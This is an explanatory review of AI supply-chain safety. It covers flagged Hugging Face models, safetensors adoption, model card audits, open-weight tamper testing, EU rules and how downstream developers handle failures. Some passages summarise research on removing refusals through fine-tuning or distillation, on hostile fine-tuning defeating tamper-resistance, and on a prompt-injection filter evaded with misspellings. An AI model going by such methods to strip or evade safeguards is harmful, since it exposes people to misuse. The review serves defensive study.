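*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged for this and other threats. Of these, 3,757 (22%) appeared in the code of public GitHub projects, across 5,040 projects in total. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 43 of which were flagged too.

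The most frequently referenced model was a test model from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated test pipelines, so the totals overstate the danger to users. The second, a sentiment classifier used in real products, appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

Developers who used flagged models may not have known about the warnings. Some may have added a model before the scanner flagged it. Others may never have seen its page, because a program can download a model by name, and no alert appears if it has been flagged. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert developers when an ordinary software package they use has a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

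They also checked how projects loaded 289 of the flagged models and found 553 places where the code could trigger the flagged problem. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or disabled an available protection. Leaving it out isn't always dangerous, because the widely used PyTorch library has blocked most such code by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. A project's exposure therefore depends partly on its PyTorch version.

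A file with malicious code harms whoever opens it, so developers have a selfish reason to avoid it. If they keep using flagged models, it is more likely because they lack information or are slow to change than because the harm falls on others.

There is certainly a lot of inertia. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects that use downloaded models. They tracked changes to the models and to ordinary software libraries over the same period:

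| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measured | 38.9% |

Developers removed a model in only 47 of the 2,814 pairs. They explained 23% of all model changes, most often citing a need for new features or for another model to test with. None of the main categories of reasons concerned security or safety. Developers made a few changes in response to usage policies or access limits, and in one case a developer switched models to avoid a licence agreement and an account requirement.

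The missing figure for version updates matters because models can change without any change to a project's code. According to Banyongrakkul and colleagues, only 12% of projects specify which version of a model to use. The rest normally get whatever is on the model's page when they next download it. If the publisher replaces a dangerous file with a safe one, most projects will receive the fix without doing anything, whereas a warning works only if each developer sees it and acts. A malicious replacement would spread just as easily as a fix.

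### Safetensors

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the names and types of the weights, followed by the numbers. It has no place for program instructions, so opening it can't run hidden code. It also loads faster. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that an outside security audit then allowed Hugging Face and its partners to move towards making safetensors the default.

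Existing models still needed converting. Hugging Face built a tool that makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and offers it to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can request this for any public model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't asked for.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model repositories that predated safetensors and that their owners had last changed in 2024. It found 418 changes that added safetensors files. In 95.7% of these, owners had accepted the conversion tool's proposals, and very few had converted a model themselves.

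Yet across about 35,000 repositories, owners had left 83.5% of the tool's pull requests open and accepted only 13.9%. The acceptance rate was higher in 2024, at 30.6%, and much higher for pull requests from Hugging Face's own staff, at 93%.

The sample of 1,032 repositories probably overstates how common adoption was. An otherwise inactive repository entered the sample only if its owner accepted a conversion proposal in 2024, because accepting one counts as changing the repository. Nearly a third of the 418 additions came on one day, 27 March 2024. A month earlier, the security company HiddenLayer had shown how attackers could hijack the converter, which had to open the unsafe files to convert them. Casey and colleagues suspect that the burst followed the release of a repaired version of the converter.

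Owners had some good reasons for caution. In the few pull requests with real discussion, they wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files, failed loading or worse results. One developer said the main attraction was faster loading, not security. On programming forums, people mostly asked how to load, save and convert the files.

Conversion also didn't remove the danger, because 98.7% of the repositories that used the tool still had the old PyTorch file alongside the new one. Keeping the old file avoids breaking older software, but anyone whose program loads it gets no protection. PyTorch's own format was still the most common in the sample in 2024.

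### Defaults or persuasion?

Safetensors has become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. The format joined the foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

Defaults probably explain this better than persuasion does. Hugging Face had a good security argument, an independent audit and a tool that did the conversion, but only about one in seven proposals succeeded. A default needs no decision from the developer. In November 2023 Hugging Face's Transformers library began saving models as safetensors unless the user chose otherwise, and Casey and colleagues found that most additions made without the conversion tool came after that month. But there were only about 18 such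 additions, and the sample excluded models created after safetensors came out, the group on which a new default should have the most effect. Counting the formats of new models just before and after November 2023 would be a much better test.

Someone still had to persuade the maintainers of a few central libraries and platforms. The format's speed also helped, and no study separates the effect of speed from that of the default.

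Other safety tools may not spread as easily this way. A properly converted file behaves like the original and costs nothing extra to run, so a developer has little reason to switch back. A guard model changes how a product behaves and adds to its running costs. Making one the default would probably get it into many more products, but some developers would then turn it off.

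## Audits of model cards and release reports

Defaults helped a safer file format spread on Hugging Face, and they have spread the model card too. Software can convert a file without the developer's help, but for a model's risks it can only add an empty heading for the developer to fill in. Three large counts of how often developers do so differ widely.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the highest count in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and searched their cards for safety-related words. All but two of the models had a card, and 376 of the 500 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

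In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's origins, licence, data and known risks. Only 9,555 of the inventories (9.76%) had an entry for safety risks.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and looked for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse. Such sections appeared in 64,116 cards, but only 2,672 of their texts were different from one another.

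| Count | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, 2026 | A word from a safety list | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | A safety-risk entry in the inventory | 9.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards, 2024 | A risk-related section | 13.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | A section that describes any risks | 2.1% |
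| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | Different texts, counting each once | 0.6% |

The choice of models explains part of the difference. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same 2024 cards, cites an earlier study of about 32,000 cards. That study found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models. Looking only at popular models therefore more than doubled the share, using the same criterion. The keyword search probably explains most of the remaining gap between 39% and 75%.

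### What the searches picked up

Chae and colleagues based their keywords on a risk guide from the US standards agency NIST. The list includes "weapon", "malware" and "misinformation", but also "capabilities", "availability" and "environment". A card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as covering both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models.

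Bias came third, with 183 models, or 37%. Its keywords are narrower, so this count is probably a better guide to how many popular models have cards that discuss a risk. But "bias" also means a type of number inside a neural network, so a card may use the word only to describe the model's architecture.

The inventory program probably made the opposite mistake and missed sections that existed. It found no entry for intended use or ethical considerations in any of the 97,940 models, although both are standard headings in model cards. It is very unlikely that nobody had written one. Erfan and colleagues warn that the program's rules may influence which fields appear, so 9.76% is probably too low.

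Their results also show how complete an empty record can look. The program gives each inventory a score out of 100. For each of five categories it calculates

category score = (fields present / total fields) × weight

and then adds up the categories and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing. Twenty of the 100 points are for required fields such as the file format and a serial number, which the program fills in itself. The worst-documented model still scored 46.6, and the average was 54.3. Almost every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

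Safety entries mostly appeared alongside other documentation. Among models with a licence, a named dataset and a link to a research paper, 29% had a safety entry, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three. This suggests that most publishers who omit risks are neglecting documentation in general rather than avoiding an awkward subject in an otherwise thorough card.

Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety words in its card. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users does not drive documentation. This is plausible and fits the idea that buyers can't easily reward safety, but download counts measure use so poorly that they might hide a weak effect.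 The earlier figures of 17% and 39% also suggest that popularity matters when the comparison includes obscure models.

### Blank forms and copied warnings

*RiskRAG* (Rao et al.) reports that 96% of the cards with risk sections copied them from a set of 2,672 cards. Most of the copied text contains no warnings. The *Catalog* paper reports that 52,983 of the 64,116 sections were Hugging Face's blank default template, which asks the developer to describe the risks. Another 1,465 had no real content for other reasons, such as only referring the reader to a different card.

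That left 9,668 cards that described any risks, about 2% of the total. Roughly 7,000 of these repeated another card's text word for word. The figures can't show who wrote the text first, because Rao and colleagues kept the most-downloaded card from each set of duplicates, which may not be the original.

Someone who converts a model to a more compact format and changes little else should copy the original warnings, and some repackagers seem to do this. Erfan and colleagues found that many of the 269 models with the top inventory score were repackaged versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

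Copying a model card after fine-tuning is riskier. Gemma 2 2B answered 16% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before Budathoki and colleagues distilled ordinary skills into it using the chat template, and 51% afterward. If the original card had reported the 16% figure, a developer who did the same distillation and copied the card would be publishing a badly wrong number.

Vague warnings are safer to copy because they are true of nearly every model. For example, one risk that Rao and colleagues collected is that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". This would still be true after any amount of fine-tuning, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models or decide what to test.

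Blank forms seem to be a fairly recent problem. In an October 2022 snapshot, about 17% of cards had a risk section and only 367 of those sections lacked risk information, so at least 13% of all cards described some risk. By July 2024, 2% of cards did. The number of cards describing a risk had roughly doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

Rao and colleagues suggest that newer models are often derived from older ones and reuse their risk sections. This reuse probably accounts for some of the duplicates, but it can't explain the fall from 13% to 2%, because a card with a copied warning still counts as describing a risk. The fall would be explained if developers had published tens of thousands of cards without changing the template.

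### Could software write the warnings?

RiskRAG is designed to automatically fill in risk information missing from model cards. Given a description of a model, it finds the most similar model cards and reports of real incidents involving similar systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrites the risks described in these sources to fit the model and matches them with likely uses and possible precautions.

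Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG on popular models whose developers had already listed risks. The best version that drew on five similar model cards found 71% of the risks on the developers' lists, but only 34% of the risks it produced matched a listed one. The rest might be real risks that the developers had left out, or might not apply to the model.

In one study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for a task in the media industry. They were more cautious and gave better reasons for their choice when they used RiskRAG's reports instead of ordinary model cards. This suggests that better documents can affect decisions, at least when a researcher has asked people to read them.

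However, RiskRAG infers a model's risks from other models and does not test the model itself. If Hugging Face offered such a tool to everyone, the share of cards with a risk section could rise sharply without anyone testing whether fine-tuned models still refuse dangerous requests.

### The risks that developers describe

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the 37,401 risks mentioned in the model cards and compared them with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

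| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Malicious use has the largest shortfall in coverage. Most of the incidents in that category were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The reason may be that developers can find bias and technical faults by testing their own model, whereas fraud depends on what someone else does with it. Developers' incentives seem a weaker explanation. A developer that bears the consequences only of problems that hurt its customers would have little reason to write about malicious use, since the victims are usually strangers. But biased and toxic output often harms outsiders too, and it is the most common subject in the cards.

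The comparison is rough because news outlets favour dramatic cases, and because the database covers all kinds of AI, while most of the models on Hugging Face are language models.

When developers mention a route to misuse, they may not explain why it matters. The card for one video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". An application builder would have to work out that scammers could use those faces to impersonate people, and then find out how easily the model would produce them.

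Chae and colleagues similarly criticise warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" with no mention of what anyone tested. They also criticise cards that omit other models' influence on training. If a developer trains a model on a teacher model's answers without disclosing it, a downstream developer can't tell whether the model's refusals come from its own developer's safety training or from imitating the teacher.

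A proposed separate "safety card" would name any teacher models and say whether the developer repeated the safety tests after distillation. It would also report how the model responded to direct requests, role-play and gradual escalation, and the least effort needed to bypass its safeguards. These facts would be much more useful than a general warning, and some would help settle the argument about whether distillation weakened the safeguards of Chinese models.

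The proposed safety card is long, though, with nine sections and dozens of boxes to tick. Developers left the existing risk section blank on more than 50,000 model cards, and publishers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues most often blamed lack of time for gaps in their documentation. A large company could complete the safety card fairly easily, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model over a weekend probably wouldn't fill it in.

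### What the largest open developers report

Large developers often publish a technical report as well as a model card. Casper and colleagues read the reports and cards for ten model families released in 2025, taking the most popular family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
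|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after someone tampers with it | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 of 10 |

The six families whose documents mention training data are Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Granite has a whole section on it, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have one to three sentences. Some of these passages cover the examples used for safety training rather than the removal of dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data, the method that seems to survive fine-tuning best. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and LLaDA-8B mention none of the five safeguards.

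Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing. They also didn't judge whether the reported measures worked, and they left out guard models. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia all publish guard models, so Alibaba has done more for safety than the few sentences in the Qwen3 report suggest.

They suggest that the gaps may exist because developers don't use these safeguards, use them without saying so, or are waiting for methods that work. The last reason is convincing for tamper-resistant training. When outside researchers attack models trained this way, even the best defences fail after a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. An attacker may be able to run thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so a developer would have little protection to report.

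The lack of an agreed standard is a weak excuse for not testing what happens when someone tampers with a model. Any company that can train a large model can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals and measure the result. Some companies may have done so without publishing the result, because it could show how little work it takes to make the model dangerous.

A larger and more recent review also found few suitable tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) looked at 37 open-weight families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and set out four evaluation practices meant to match the particular risks of open weights. Developers followed all four for one family and none for most. Casper worked on both reviews, so they aren't fully independent, but the second shows that the lack of testing extends beyond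 the ten families in the first.

### What the gpt-oss report adds

Of the model families in Casper and colleagues' audit, only gpt-oss has published tampering tests. It stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability even after the company's staff tried to make it dangerous.

When a developer deliberately tries to make its own model dangerous, the result stays useful after other companies fine-tune the model. An ordinary refusal rate applies to the model as tested, and later fine-tuning can make it inaccurate. But if OpenAI's own staff tried hard and couldn't push the model past a certain level of danger, a company that trains it on tax questions is unlikely to do so by accident. The result could still go out of date if attackers find better training methods or give the model better tools.

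METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, compared what OpenAI had published about these tests with a list of recommendations. One recommendation was to show which failures were due to refusals and which to lack of ability. A model that fails a question about growing a virus may not know the answer or may be refusing to give it, and removing the refusals eliminates only the second kind of failure. OpenAI published several graphs for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing, along with details of the training.

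OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for high capability, such as which human experts a model would have to beat. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. A downstream developer can therefore learn that gpt-oss fell below the threshold, but not exactly where the threshold was or how close the model came.

OpenAI is unusually open about such gaps in the gpt-oss model card. An appendix lists the recommendations the company adopted and those it did not.

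### Do open developers disclose less?

Companies that release their model weights score above average on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose. They are therefore not generally more secretive than other developers. However, the index covers many subjects besides safety, and an average can hide big differences between companies, such as those between Google's model cards and Alibaba's.

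The two reviews of safety testing show that open developers report little about tampering. The reviews include only open-weight models, so they also can't show whether closed developers report more about the risks that matter for their own products.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that Google lets customers fine-tune several Gemini models through its cloud service, with safety mitigations in place. Google also releases the weights of its less advanced Gemma models, which the institute lists as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. Since Google made both, the difference in safeguards is more likely to come from who holds the weights than from the company's attitude to safety.

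The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gives the same verdict on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1. It makes a stronger claim than Casper and colleagues do, because it treats the safeguards as absent, not just unmentioned. The entries cite the companies' own release pages, which can't prove that the companies did nothing else. But the claim is plausible because known tamper-resistance methods have performed poorly.

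Missing documents may also matter less for an open-weight model, since anyone with the equipment can test it. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI downloaded the weights and tested the safeguards itself. Few downstream developers could repeat that work, and outside testers will only ever test a small share of the models on Hugging Face.

### Use policies and licences

An acceptable-use policy lists what people may not do with a model. It can spread through the supply chain if the licence requires later developers to accept it, as Llama's does. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models had cards that mentioned such a policy.

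They didn't count Qwen, which made up another 19% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. American courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen. A downstream developer could follow every document that came with a Qwen model and still break Alibaba's policy without knowing it exists.

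### Legal duties to pass on information

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to give information and documentation to firms that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. Providers can meet this duty by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a standard documentation form. Providers of the most advanced models also have to evaluate them, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) explains.

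Audits of public model cards may miss some of this information, because a provider can send it directly to its business customers. The audits are also an early test of the law, because the European Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026. Casper and colleagues chose their models in October 2025, and Chae and colleagues collected their cards in January 2026.

Developers of many open-weight models are exempt from the duty to inform downstream firms. According to Chae and colleagues, the exemption applies if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model card often provides enough of this information. The law therefore gives open developers a reason to publish a card, but they can qualify for the exemption without writing anything about safety tests.

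The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate the number is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Small models like this are easy to download and run, so many of the models that developers modify most freely are likely to be exempt.

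California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has a higher training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't apply to most open-weight models.

The EU rules can also apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines published in July 2025, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. Cursor's vice president estimated that only a quarter of the total computing for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. If that is right, the further training used about three times as much computing as the base model, which is well over the threshold.

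Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Training a small model on 15,000 instructions probably takes a few millionths, so the developer would have no new documentation duty as a model provider. Yet in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, that amount of training badly weakened Gemma's refusals.

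## What downstream developers say they do

A warning in a model card helps only if someone downstream reads it and acts on it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied how developers who build on other people's models deal with possible failures. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 more and compared the answers with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database.

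To find interviewees, the researchers wrote to 667 people on Hugging Face. Only 13 took part, so they added five of their own contacts and later dropped two people whose answers weren't useful. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers removed those who lacked relevant experience, gave unconvincing accounts of their projects or failed attention checks.

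The interviewers asked about "AI safety", which the developers mostly took to mean invented answers, leaked data, bias and unreliability. When someone raised a subject like superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back to immediate failures. The study therefore covers the everyday faults of AI products but offers little evidence of how developers think about catastrophic misuse.

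### Concern and practice

Survey respondents rated all eight possible concerns, from biased training data to malicious use, as important, with averages between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5. People can call a risk important without acting on it, so respondents' accounts of what they do are more informative. The survey scored these from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

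| Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) | Survey average (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
| Repeatedly refining the model or system | 11 | 3.04 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on failures | 9 | 2.86 |
| Relying on the supplying company | 8 | No figure |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | 7 | No figure |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 | No figure |
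| Studying information about the model | 5 | No figure |

To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. That rule excluded filtering and monitoring, so the best evidence on both comes from the interviews, where seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned them. One of the seven ran Llama Guard on the model's outputs, and another used simple text patterns to remove private information. Some of the other nine may also have had filters but not mentioned them.

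Few interviewees described studying a model before choosing it. Half trusted the company that supplied it, and one said of Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Relying on the supplier may be reasonable for a hosted service with the provider's filters, but it is riskier for someone who downloads a Llama model, because Meta's guard model is a separate download.

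Malicious use came up in only five interviews, although it featured in 28% of the recorded incidents. When the survey asked about it directly, respondents rated it 4.35 out of 5, so developers seem to care about misuse when someone reminds them of it. For misuse, 27% gave testing a low priority or didn't do it, compared with 16% for a model's own bad behaviour. Misuse may be harder to test for, which could also explain why model cards seldom mention it. Another possible reason is that firms bear too little of the harm, but respondents tested almost as rarely for problems with data, which can hurt the firm itself.

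### What counts as testing

Testing was the most common practice in the interviews, but the amount of work it involved varied greatly. One developer picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe. Others used a second model to grade the outputs, or sent the worst-scoring ones to human reviewers.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found a similar range when they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through hosted services. Their practices ran from "vibe checks", where someone tries the product and judges whether the answers feel right, to organised evaluation programmes. The researchers defend vibe checks as a sensible response to software that can answer the same question differently each time. But a vibe check is unlikely to catch a rare failure, or one that appears only when somebody attacks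 the product.

Some teams measured a problem but couldn't fix it because they couldn't tell whether it came from their prompts, the documents retrieved by search, or the model itself. Such a team might buy a guard model when it needed to correct a document. The interviews covered product quality in general, so they don't show how often this happens with safety problems.

Lack of resources can't be the only reason for weak testing, because teams at Microsoft report it too. A study of those teams by Nahar and others, cited by van der Maden and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36% reported proper evaluation mechanisms, and 47% chose their measures ad hoc.

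Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also rely heavily on people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% let an agent take at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the limit is probably higher now.

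In the same survey, 70% of developers used existing models with written instructions and did not retrain the weights. The damage that fine-tuning does to safety training mostly doesn't affect these developers, unless a supplier has already fine-tuned the model. They get whatever refusal behavior the supplier left in the model.

### How developers rank their obstacles

Gao and colleagues also took 11 obstacles from the interviews and asked survey respondents how much they agreed that each one made failures harder to deal with.

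| Obstacle | Survey average (1 to 5) | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation | 4.26 | 4 |
| Lack of staff | 4.26 | 5 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 3 |
| Lack of monitoring systems | 4.20 | 2 |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4.17 | 4 |
| Unreliable methods | 4.13 | 7 |
| Lack of benchmarks | 4.09 | 6 |
| Difficulty of monitoring and updating models | 4.08 | 4 |
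| Unclear policies | 4.01 | 6 |
| Lack of money and time | 4.00 | 6 |
| Trade-off between performance and mitigation | 3.72 | 3 |

The order of the first ten means little. Their averages differ by about a quarter of a point, and if individual answers typically vary by a point, an average of 86 answers has a margin of error of about 0.2. The order was also different in the interviews, where unreliable methods came first and documentation came much lower. The low score for the trade-off is more likely to reflect a real difference, though 64% of respondents still agreed that it was a problem.

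At first sight, this ranking is evidence against the view that safeguards fail to spread mainly because they slow products down, make them less useful, or take too much money and time. If the trade-off with speed and usefulness were the main obstacle, we would expect it to rank near the top. Lack of money and time also ranks low, second from last.

A lack of staff is also a cost problem, because a company could hire a specialist in AI failures but has decided to spend the money elsewhere. An engineer sees this as a staff shortage, while the manager who refused the post sees it as a budget decision. The survey went to people working in IT, most of whom had five years' experience or less with this kind of AI. Poor documentation also adds to staff costs, since someone has to run the tests that the supplier didn't report.

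The list also left out economic incentives, so respondents couldn't say that customers never ask for safeguards or that their employer would gain nothing by preventing harm to strangers. The ranking suggests that missing information is an obstacle, which is consistent with audits of model cards, but it can't show whether developers would add more safeguards if they had the information.

Self-reports probably also make developers look more careful than they are. People who agree to talk about AI safety are likely to be more interested in it than those who don't, and few people like to tell a researcher that they skip tests. Blaming a supplier's documents is also more comfortable than blaming one's own priorities. Gao and colleagues did not observe anyone at work, so they couldn't correct for these biases.

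### Someone else's job

An engineer may also leave out a safeguard because it seems to be someone else's responsibility. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI in eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across four continents. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment and referrals, and all but one were men.

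Programmers usually divide a large system into modules, self-contained parts that one team can build without knowing how the others work. Widder and Nafus argue that this habit affects what engineers feel responsible for. Their participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always said that preventing it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

One participant who worked far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines. If a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels, he said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain built translation demonstrations from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the software he had built on. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and the client to bear the final responsibility. Further downstream, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality products for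 the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers. He worried more about his supplier, Facebook, whose platform he didn't trust.

If upstream engineers leave safety to the client and downstream developers leave it to the supplier, the work may not get done, even though both groups might be acting reasonably on what they know. The two sets of interviews cover different people and products, so they don't prove that this happens in any particular supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began and each firm can plausibly blame another.

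Better documents would solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several firms' components work together, so no supplier could have documented it beforehand.

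Widder and Nafus's interviews also help explain why model cards are often thin. One team gave its first model card to a contractor because such tasks can take surprisingly long. Other engineers saw this work as an internal hurdle before release and preferred building features that customers would see. One participant said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

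An engineer may neglect a safeguard because it is no one's job, even if it would save the employer money. This explanation differs from the economic theory that firms bear too little of the harm. If no one has the job, making the company liable would help only if its managers then assigned it to someone. Putting a named person in charge might help even without a change in the law.

The interviews also contain exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of its software. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into software that identifies the person. Nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules. Widder and Nafus think that such rules, along with well-known scandals, made privacy and bias easier to discuss at work than other harms.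 The study appeared before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the publicity about language models since then has made misuse easier to discuss too.

### Problems that developers record

Researchers can check what developers tell them against public project records. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, read the issue reports of 31 open-source projects that use other people's models. An issue report is a public note about a bug, a question or a request. They found 840 reports about the models and sorted the 915 problems in them into seven categories.

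There is no safety category. The largest category, with 178 problems, covers difficulties in using a model, such as data in the wrong shape. The next largest, with 172, covers poor performance and output. Only six problems concern access and security. In one, a flood of automated downloads of a project's model files disrupted its service.

Documentation accounted for 115 problems, more than half of which were requests for guidance, such as how to use a custom model. Gao and colleagues had in mind missing records of a model's failure risks, so the count may support the survey less than it seems to. Some survey respondents who complained of poor documentation may have meant bad instructions, and a longer safety section in a model card wouldn't help them.

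Problems with models took an average of 40 days to resolve, compared with 26 days for other problems in the same projects, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Problems with training and evaluating models took an average of 202 days. Long delays are consistent with a shortage of staff or skills, but some of these problems would take any team a long time to fix.

The lack of safety reports doesn't prove that developers ignored safety. The projects came from a dataset collected in July 2023, and commercial teams keep most of their records private. Issue reports also work best for faults that users can see. Someone who loses money to an AI-generated scam, for example, won't usually know which open-source project to complain to. Developers did sometimes consider the risk of misuse when deciding whether to add a feature.

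A search specifically for security found much more. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) trained a classifier that found about 313,000 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub. They read a sample of 753 and recorded the problems and any solutions that developers proposed.

| Subject | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software and infrastructure | 945 | 369 |
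| Outside tools, packages and services | 339 | 289 |
| The model's inputs and outputs | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Only about 16% of the problems concerned models or data, partly because the definition of security includes anything that makes a system unavailable. The most common type of problem was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability. Developers proposed only 20 solutions for every 100 problems with models, compared with 85 for every 100 problems with outside tools. They could often replace a faulty package with a newer version, but when a model was faulty they mostly changed the prompt or worked around the fault.

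In some of the discussions, developers complained that content filters were easy to bypass or blocked harmless material. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel project, for example, a filter rejected safe output, and users of a tool for detecting malicious prompts found that misspelled words got past it. These complaints are about the same trade-off that Gao and colleagues' respondents ranked last. Developers who have never run a filter have had little chance to encounter it, and Gao and colleagues didn't ask which respondents had run one.

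## Case reports on shared safety classifiers

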